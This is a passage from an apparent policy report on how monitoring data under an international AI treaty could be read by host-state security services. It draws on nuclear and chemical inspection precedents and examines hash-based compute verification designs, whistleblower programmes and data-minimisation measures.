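Iran did not restore the monitoring. The IAEA reported in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, two of their main components, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and would not be able to restore it.

An AI treaty body would lose more from this arrangement. Uranium and centrifuges still exist after a gap in monitoring, so inspectors can try to find and count them. Inspectors can also recount chips, but a finished training run may leave nothing at the site except a file that somebody has already copied elsewhere. In the 471 days between 23 February 2021 and 9 June 2022, the example site could have completed about 800 illegal runs of 14 hours each before anyone abroad saw any footage. Sealed storage at the site would therefore suit an AI treaty only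 if inspectors could open it every few days, or if other readings left the country immediately.

Iran argues that it had no legal duty to keep the extra cameras. In a communication circulated by the IAEA in June 2025, it said that it had continued these measures for a year after the American withdrawal without getting anything in return. The argument is fair for the cameras, which came from a political deal that the United States had abandoned first. It is weaker for the rule requiring early notice of new nuclear plants, which Iran also stopped applying in 2021 and which the IAEA considers part of the binding agreement.

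The binding agreement lasted longer. Iran says the IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, out of 682 in the 32 countries with a similar legal status. These inspections largely ended in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement terminated in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. By November 2026 inspectors had visited only one Iranian facility since the first attacks, the Bushehr nuclear power plant (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The IAEA had been unable to check Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade.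 It also did not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

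Earlier that month Iran had told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody disclosed or misused what inspectors learned. Grossi had earlier called claims that IAEA data helped the attackers an "absurd narrative", according to Iran International. Iran's complaint doesn't show that the agency leaked anything. But a government that expects an attack has a reason to withhold locations, including those in a compute registry, from any international body, however strict its secrecy rules.

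### Russian stations that stopped transmitting

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a worldwide network of 337 facilities for detecting nuclear explosions, including 80 stations that monitor the air for radioactive particles. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects the data, but the host country controls each station, according to The Fiji Times. The host can therefore easily interrupt the flow of data.

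On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site on Russia's White Sea coast killed at least five people. Analysts at the Middlebury Institute, an American research centre, concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The first Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. By 13 August only two of the seven Russian particle detectors were sending data, and two more had resumed by 20 August, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019). The CTBTO's head said the two that resumed were also sending the data they had not sent earlier, according to RFE/RL's *Silence At Russian Nuclear-Monitoring Stations Fuels Fears Over Extent Of Deadly Blast*.

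Russian officials blamed the outages on "communication and network issues". Anne Pellegrino, an expert at the James Martin Center, told DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia apparently wanted to keep others from learning about a radiation release. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), a guest post on Arms Control Wonk, raised the question of whether the outages were a coincidence. If each of seven stations were out of order a tenth of the time, independently of the others, at least five would be down together on only about one day in 5,700. A fault in a shared network would make this far more likely, so the timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that anyone switched the stations off.

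Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that sending the monitoring data was "strictly voluntary for any country". His claim had some legal basis, because the nuclear test-ban treaty has never entered into force and its monitoring network runs provisionally. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that began provisional monitoring before all its main members had ratified it would be open to the same argument.

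All 184 signatories at the time, including the United States, could receive the CTBTO's readings, which is probably why the outage attracted so much suspicion. When the data is shared, many governments can see a gap at once, and a member does not have to trust the organisation's analysis. Sharing it is acceptable partly because a reading of radioactive dust reveals little about any private person. If an AI treaty shared workload declarations as widely, every member's intelligence agencies would know about the biotechnology firm's work, not only those of the host state and the two governments that MIRI's draft treaty favours.

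### Which copies the rules protect

IAEA surveillance cameras record inside sealed housings, and newer models encrypt and electronically sign each image so that inspectors can detect a forgery. At many sites the equipment also sends data to the agency remotely. This would have made the Iranian arrangement less damaging, because a host can't take back footage that has already reached Vienna, although it can still cut the connection, as Russia was suspected of doing.

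The standard safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not share what it learns with any other state, with narrow exceptions for its governing board and staff who need the information. For especially sensitive plant designs, a state can ask inspectors to read the documents on the state's premises and leave them there, so the documents stay where domestic law applies, as training code does under MIRI's draft.

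Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed confidentiality annex, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague may request only the information they need and must take as little as possible away from a site. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. Where it can, the OPCW stores confidential data in a form that doesn't directly identify the plant. However, the annex also lets member states receive one another's declarations so that they can judge compliance for themselves.

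International organisations also have legal immunities. Under the IAEA's agreement on privileges and immunities, its archives and all documents it owns or holds are inviolable wherever they are, and its property is immune from search and seizure. A similar clause in an AI treaty would forbid Chinese or Russian officers from opening the treaty body's recorder at the example site, even though the recorder is in the host state.

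None of these rules removes the copies the host state already has. Nuclear operators keep accounts of their material, and each state must run its own accounting system, whose findings the IAEA checks. Chemical companies report to a national authority, which sends declarations to the OPCW in The Hague. The table compares these records with their closest counterparts under an AI treaty.

| Existing record | Who produces it | Copy that international rules protect | Copy that the state can use | AI counterpart |
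|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material accounts | Operator and state nuclear authority | The IAEA's | The originals | Compute registry |
| Chemical industry declarations | Companies and national authority | The OPCW's, though member states also receive declarations | The originals | Workload declarations |
| IAEA camera footage | IAEA | The footage, wherever it is stored | Normally none | Footage from the treaty body's own cameras |
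| Test-ban station readings | Station in the host state | None that is secret from member governments | The station's own data | Readings from meters that the host operates |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a state to use confidential data it receives from the OPCW only in connection with its rights and duties under the convention. This rule does not cover data that a national authority collects from its own country's companies. An AI treaty could apply the same limit to both kinds of data.

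The 1998 US act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention protects companies' confidential information from public disclosure, but requires officials to give it to other federal agencies to enforce the act "or any other law". A company's chemical declaration could therefore become evidence in an unrelated case. If Congress copied that clause for an AI treaty, a tax or immigration investigator might be able to use the example site's workload declarations.

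Legal protection of monitoring data also depends on preventing espionage. In May 2025 the IAEA reported "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The documents included questions that inspectors planned to ask during inspections, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. Iran called the accusation slander and said the agency had offered no proof. The IAEA's report did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents, so outsiders can't judge whether encryption would have protected them. If the agency is right, Iran obtained files that were supposed to be inviolable and could prepare its answers in advance.

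### Can a treaty override an intelligence law?

Domestic law does not excuse a breach of a treaty, and the IAEA applied this rule to Iran after its 2025 law. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recalled Grossi's position that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Inspectors were still shut out of nearly every site. How officials inside a country act depends much more on how its legal system ranks the treaty than on this rule, and the three main powers each rank treaties differently.

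China's constitution does not say whether treaties or statutes prevail when they conflict. Some Chinese statutes give treaties priority in their own field, but the National Intelligence Law has no such clause. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 commits China to carrying out its treaties in good faith. It also says that treaties may not conflict with the constitution, and that applying them may not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests. A Ministry of State Security officer who wanted the operator's workload declarations could cite that security exception. China's legislature could prevent this by amending the intelligence and data laws when it ratified the treaty, but a general promise to respect confidentiality would leave the officer's powers intact.

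Russia's constitution is more favourable to treaties on paper. Under Article 15, a treaty prevails over a conflicting federal law, and the Supreme Court has applied this to treaties that parliament accepted by passing a law. A treaty clause forbidding the FSB to copy workload declarations should therefore override the agency's 2026 power to copy databases. But under a 2020 amendment to Article 79, Russia does not carry out an international body's decision if it relies on interpreting a treaty in a way that conflicts with the constitution. The Constitutional Court decides whether there is a conflict.

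The amendment concerns later decisions more than the treaty's text, which is another reason to name the protected files in the treaty. Even a clear prohibition would be hard to enforce against SORM because its interception is hidden.

In the United States, the constitution makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", but federal statutes have the same rank. When the two conflict, courts apply the later one, as the Supreme Court held in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). A treaty can override an earlier statute this way only if it is "self-executing", meaning that courts can apply it without further legislation. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the court held that a treaty that is not self-executing can bind the country internationally without being enforceable in American courts. An AI treaty would therefore need either very clear wording or a new statute to limit Section 702 surveillance, and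 a later Congress could reverse the limit.

Congress has also reserved powers for the president in laws that implement arms-control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention has no such general exception. American negotiators would have trouble objecting to China's security exception while the United States keeps this power.

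In all three countries, the safest course would be to name the intelligence powers the treaty restricts and to change domestic laws before monitoring starts. Negotiators could make data exchange conditional on those changes. An operator who received an unlawful demand could then cite a specific law, though this would not prevent secret violations.

### The preference for remote monitoring

An AI treaty would probably rely heavily on remote instruments if it followed earlier treaties with many members. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 Uppsala University study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutional inspectors, who work for an international organisation, used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other directly.

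The form of inspection largely followed the number of treaty members. Treaties between two countries used state-on-state inspection 95% of the time, while 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with more members used institutional inspectors. The 1987 American–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles used the older state-on-state model. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. Inspectors can detect a missile leaving a factory by watching the gate, but a data centre's most important product can leave through a cable, so inspectors monitoring AI would need readings from inside.

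The ratio is only a rough guide, because the study came out of a two-day research event and a few large organisations, such as the IAEA and the CTBTO, account for much of the world's remote monitoring. These organisations may prefer remote monitoring because they have so many sites to cover. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Their preference is not evidence that remote monitoring keeps data safer from the host.

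Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a monitoring network for AI as the main source of information, using data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger some inspections, because states have often been unwilling to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would make inspections quicker, but much of the data would come from companies and authorities in the host state. The government could read it before the treaty body did, and could learn which patterns trigger an inspection.

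They list several weaknesses in the comparison with arms control: the same cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, AI changes much faster than chemical weapons, and an AI company may pay an engineer several times an inspector's salary. They omit the host's access to data about private customers, which matters at least as much for the example site.

### Inspection data and the host's own population

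No published account of the disputes in Iran and Russia describes the host using inspection data against its own population, and there appears to be no public record of this happening with other nuclear or chemical inspections. The lack of known cases offers limited reassurance, because security services rarely explain how they found a suspect and had little reason to use nuclear data this way.

The Iranian state owns most of the country's nuclear sites. Its security services can vet the staff, check who enters and question anyone they like, so they would learn little new about the workers from footage of a centrifuge hall. They would also learn little new from a uranium inventory, which the government's own agency helps to compile. Foreigners learn the most from nuclear inspections, which explains why Iran and Russia were suspected of hiding things rather than reading too much of the monitoring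 data.

Chemical inspections are a closer comparison because they cover private companies, but the declarations mostly concern chemicals, quantities and plants. The AI treaty's records would describe the work that tenants run on the example site's machines, whereas a chemical plant doesn't hold its customers' research or correspondence.

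## Verification designs that limit what the host can read

Engineers have proposed ways to check what AI chips did without showing anyone the code, data or customers involved. Most of this work aims to keep a country's secrets from foreign inspectors. An article in Lawfare presented "privacy-preserving" computing as a way for the United States and China to verify each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. A tenant at the example site also has to worry about the host state, and a design that stops a foreign inspector may not stop a local officer with a legal demand. We infer how well these designs would protect data from the host's own security service by looking at where they leave it readable.

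Papers in this field call the inspected party the prover and the inspecting party the verifier. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) assumes that the prover may be "a colluding pact of a government and all its domestic companies". This assumption is sensible for catching a state that cheats, but it leaves out a company or tenant that wants to keep its work private from the government.

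In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) extend confidentiality to include the privacy of people whose data are in AI datasets. They also warn that unrestrained verification could centralise information and power.

### Hashes and commitments

Cankaya's design relies on hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can calculate from data with a public formula. The same data always give the same hash. With a good formula, it is practically impossible to work back from the hash to the data, or to find two files with the same hash.

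A hash can serve as a commitment, which fixes a record without revealing it. The operator hands over the hash first and the record later, and the recipient recalculates the hash to check that nobody has changed the record.

Suppose the operator commits to a log entry recording that 200 chips ran for 14 hours, written as 20014. A toy formula squares the number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. The result is 491, which is all the operator sends to the treaty body. A month later the treaty body asks for the entry. If the operator produces 20014, the formula gives 491 again. If someone has changed 14 hours to 13, the formula gives 344 for 20013, and the treaty body can see that the results don't match.

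The toy formula has fewer than a thousand possible results, so many other entries also give 491. A typical real hash is 256 bits long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A secure commitment to such a short entry would also mix in a long, secret random number. Otherwise, someone who knew the format could hash every plausible combination of chips and hours until one matched.

### From the cable to the verdict

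At the example site, Cankaya's system would work as follows:

1. Network taps on the cables copy the traffic between groups of a few hundred chips and the outside. They calculate hashes of the traffic without interpreting it.
2. The hashes go to the treaty body. The operator receives an identical signal and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the readable traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest, an index of which hashes belong to which job.
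4. The treaty body picks hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
5. The operator feeds those data into a sealed audit room inside the data centre. The room has at least three small computer clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and tests whether it followed the rules.
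6. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, both sides receive the result. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

The operator fails the check outright if the data are missing or don't match their hash. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.

Random sampling keeps the number of reruns low. If a share *p* of jobs broke the rules, the chance that *n* random checks would miss all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if 3,000 checks find nothing, the treaty body can be 95% confident that violations make up less than 0.1% of jobs, however large the site is.

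Cankaya assumes about 17 billion requests a day for 200,000 chips, which would mean 1.7 billion at the example site. With 3,000 checks a day, the treaty body would test about one request in 570,000, so the design shows it very little. The operator cannot know which requests the treaty body will pick, so it must keep a great deal of data to be able to produce any of them.

### Where readable data remain

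| Place | Readable contents | Who guards it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants' rented machines | Code and data while a job runs | Operator | Host state's |
| Operator's evidence store | Copied traffic and the manifest | Operator | Host state's |
| Audit room | The samples under examination | Host and treaty body together | Host state's, unless the treaty grants immunity |
| Treaty body's headquarters | None, only hashes and verdicts | Treaty body | The headquarters country's, subject to immunity |

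The evidence store is the main weakness, because operators today normally cannot read a tenant's code and data, and the store could hold some of that material in readable form. Baker and colleagues note that taps between chips are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the decryption key. The audit room also needs readable traffic. In Cankaya's design, the private version of the manifest can include tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The news organisation's questions about its leaked documents could therefore be stored in a searchable index at the site.

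A security service could get this material without defeating any of the technology. In China, officers could demand the store under Article 35 of the Data Security Law. In Russia, the FSB could order a copy of the manifest by treating it as a database. American agencies could use a warrant or a Section 702 directive targeting a foreign tenant, and British police could use a warrant.

The audit room is safer because the treaty body helps guard it and only samples enter, but the host's cluster would process those samples in readable form. Comparing outputs should stop that cluster from sending anything out. However, Cankaya is less strict about leaks to the host than about leaks to the verifier, writing that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier".

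*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposed sending the requested data to a privacy-preserving verification facility for auditing. If the facility were in a third country, the host's officers could not simply demand its copy, though they could still demand the operator's original. Cankaya's later design keeps all confidential data, including encrypted copies, inside the monitored site.

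Protecting monitoring data from the foreign verifier conflicts with protecting it from the host. Storing the data at the site keeps it out of the verifier's reach but leaves it subject to the host's law. Sending it abroad has the opposite effect.

A zero-knowledge proof might avoid this conflict. It shows mathematically that a calculation followed a rule without revealing the private data used in it. If tenants could produce the proofs themselves, the operator might not need a readable copy of the data. But proofs still take a lot of computation. In one experiment cited by Cankaya, one chip needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

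### How ready the mechanisms are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. The table gives their assessment of each layer's readiness. Zero-knowledge proofs and the inferences about what the host could still learn are this report's additions.

| Mechanism | Readiness | What the host could still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Some are common, but current versions are probably hackable | Little if they work, much if officers can bypass them |
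| Network taps | Need engineering and testing; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Whatever the operator stores for checks |
| Power and other physical sensors, with reruns | Technical problems remain, and sensors need manufacturing and installation | Stored data for reruns, and any readings the operator can see |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start with little preparation | Which employees the programme covers |
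| Interviews | Could start with little preparation | Who attended, and the answers if an official is present |
| National intelligence work | Already in use | Nothing new from the treaty |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work for smaller models at high cost | Little, if tenants produce the proofs |

Confidential Computing, one of the chip features, is already designed for something close to the tenant's problem. Its usual commercial purpose is to keep a cloud company from seeing the jobs customers run on its machines. NVIDIA, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried the technology in confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions and related security hardware. A security service with access to the building, or influence over the chip's manufacturer,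 would have a much better chance of defeating the protection than an ordinary hacker.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that verification of AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme in the report would need special-purpose hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides had verified. Cankaya wants a system that takes only weeks or months to deploy, but asked that *If you can't trust, then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, stress that many pieces still need extensive work.

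The design is also closer to ready for running finished models (inference) than for training them. Cankaya has shown that a computer can exactly reproduce the output of a small finished model. In the discussion of the paper, a critic accepted this for inference but argued that training is much harder to rerun exactly. Cankaya suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. The main limits in MIRI's draft treaty apply to training, so if such a treaty took effect soon, inspectors would probably need to read code and data directly.

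*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by the names, inspections would belong to the first, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and monitored chips and cables to the third. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. For tenants, proof-based methods look the most promising, because the other two usually leave an inspector or the operator with material they can read.

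### Protecting whistleblowers from their own government

Baker and colleagues' plan for whistleblowers is the clearest exception to the field's focus on foreign spies. They expect a government might block or alter reports and punish the people who make them. Ordinary secure internet tools, such as VPNs and the anonymity network Tor, were not designed for people whose computers may have backdoors or who may be under video surveillance.

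Their alternative is a building that the verifier physically secures, perhaps near the company's offices. The treaty would require the company to send relevant employees there regularly, for visits of equal length, so that an engineer who reported a hidden data centre would look no different from a colleague who reported nothing. Inside, employees could check their employer's declarations against what they know, using a screen that neither side's representatives can see.

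In Russia, SORM could expose an engineer who connected even once to the treaty body's servers. Regular visits would help by making contact with the treaty body routine. They would not help much if only five people knew about the hidden site, since security service officers could question all five. The service would also learn from the visitor list which employees the treaty body considered relevant.

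Visiting every employee would be impractical at the largest companies. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000, so Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff. They suggest financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, but doubt that incentives would always overcome a determined government's secrecy and its employees' loyalty. They also decline to recommend developing better lie detectors for interviews because governments could abuse them.

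### Daley's feedback loop

More checking can create pressure for more disclosure. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, considers a US–China agreement to declare and monitor large training runs. Each extra assurance may expose valuable information, so governments restrict access. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying.

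Daley argues that even narrow reports can reveal a lot when analysts combine them. A series of compliance results might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find violations but also draw such conclusions, including from old data.

Cankaya's design is a partial answer to this argument. Raising the number of checks from 300 to 3,000 lets the treaty body rule out violations above about 0.1%, instead of 1%, and it still receives only hashes and verdicts, not the contents of the jobs. Daley's point about patterns still applies, because the number of hashes would probably reveal how much traffic a site handles. The public version of the manifest, if the operator writes one, would also show which hashes belong to a model's answers and which to a file download.

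The argument is stronger for the host's access, which Daley does not discuss. Longer storage and more detailed manifests would make checks more reliable but also give the host's security service more to read. The feedback loop would not restrain this, since a government that doesn't fear its own spying has no reason to object to a larger store on its territory. The objection would have to come from other governments whose companies rent machines there. The United States might object on behalf of an American tenant in Guizhou, for example, but no foreign government would do so for a Chinese tenant.

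As a remedy, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party should be able to audit what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Daley considers this approach unproven against a hostile state. To protect tenants, the audit would also have to record what the host's authorities read, and the tenants would have to receive the results.

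### Four ways to limit access

Treaty designers could collect less, keep decryption keys outside the host state, delete records early, or publish only a pass or fail result.

| Measure | Records it protects from the host | Cost in detection |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Code, training data and tenant details that nobody records | Coarse readings cannot confirm which model or data a job used |
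| Keeping keys abroad | Footage and readings from the treaty body's own instruments | Small while data flow, but the host can still cut the connection |
| Deleting early | Old traffic, manifests, declarations and footage | Inspectors cannot recheck old work with better tools |
| Publishing only pass or fail | None of the originals; only limits what the treaty body's files contain | Faults are harder to tell from violations |

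Collecting less data is the most dependable protection, because nobody can demand a record that doesn't exist. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing power among the things governments could verify now or soon. Classifying computing work by power use and bandwidth, as MIRI suggests, would not expose code or training data, but Baker and colleagues find it too coarse to meet any of their verification goals by itself. It might help enforce a limit on training, but it could not show whether a model had learned from forbidden data.

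Keeping encryption keys abroad would protect camera footage from the host, as the dispute over Apple's iCloud keys suggests, but it would not protect the operator's evidence store. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could read sensor logs at the site under the owner's supervision, because sending the logs off-site might create security risks. That would reassure a host worried about hidden transmitters, but the owner could probably see the readings too.

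Early deletion would do the most to limit what the host can read in the evidence store. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping data for perhaps a few days when checks find no discrepancy. At the example site, keeping records for three days instead of 90 would shrink the store by about 97%. However, a security service that copied the records every day would still have all of them. The treaty body would also be unable to examine old records with newer software, an option Cankaya considers an important advantage.

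Baker and colleagues also suggest letting data owners keep their own logs and submit them when asked. The biotechnology firm could then store its records in its home country, if the operator kept no readable copy. The treaty body could also pick a random sample of the hashes before it knows what they represent, so that the operator stores only the data behind that sample. With a smaller sample, the treaty body could miss more small violations.

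Reporting only a pass or fail result protects secrets mainly from foreigners. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would receive everything in the treaty body's files, so they would have less to misuse if those files contained only pass or fail results. The host would also receive the results. If a check failed, the result could identify the suspicious hashes, and a security service could use the manifest to find the tenant.

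Such a short answer also makes disputes harder to settle. Cankaya notes that a mismatch does not show whether someone cheated or a stray cosmic ray changed a bit. If results were unclear, Baker and colleagues would first ask questions, then conduct a focused investigation and, if necessary, let the verifier read the code. Tenants whose results were disputed could therefore lose the protection.

None of the four measures can hide the compute registry from the state that compiles it. Hashing the treaty body's copy would leave the ministry's original readable, and early deletion would not work for a list the ministry has to keep current. Cankaya's system needs such a list too, since taps can monitor only the data centres the verifier knows about. When a reader pointed this out, Cankaya agreed that tracking chips was a very important problem but left it outside the paper's scope because its solutions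 were more political than technical.
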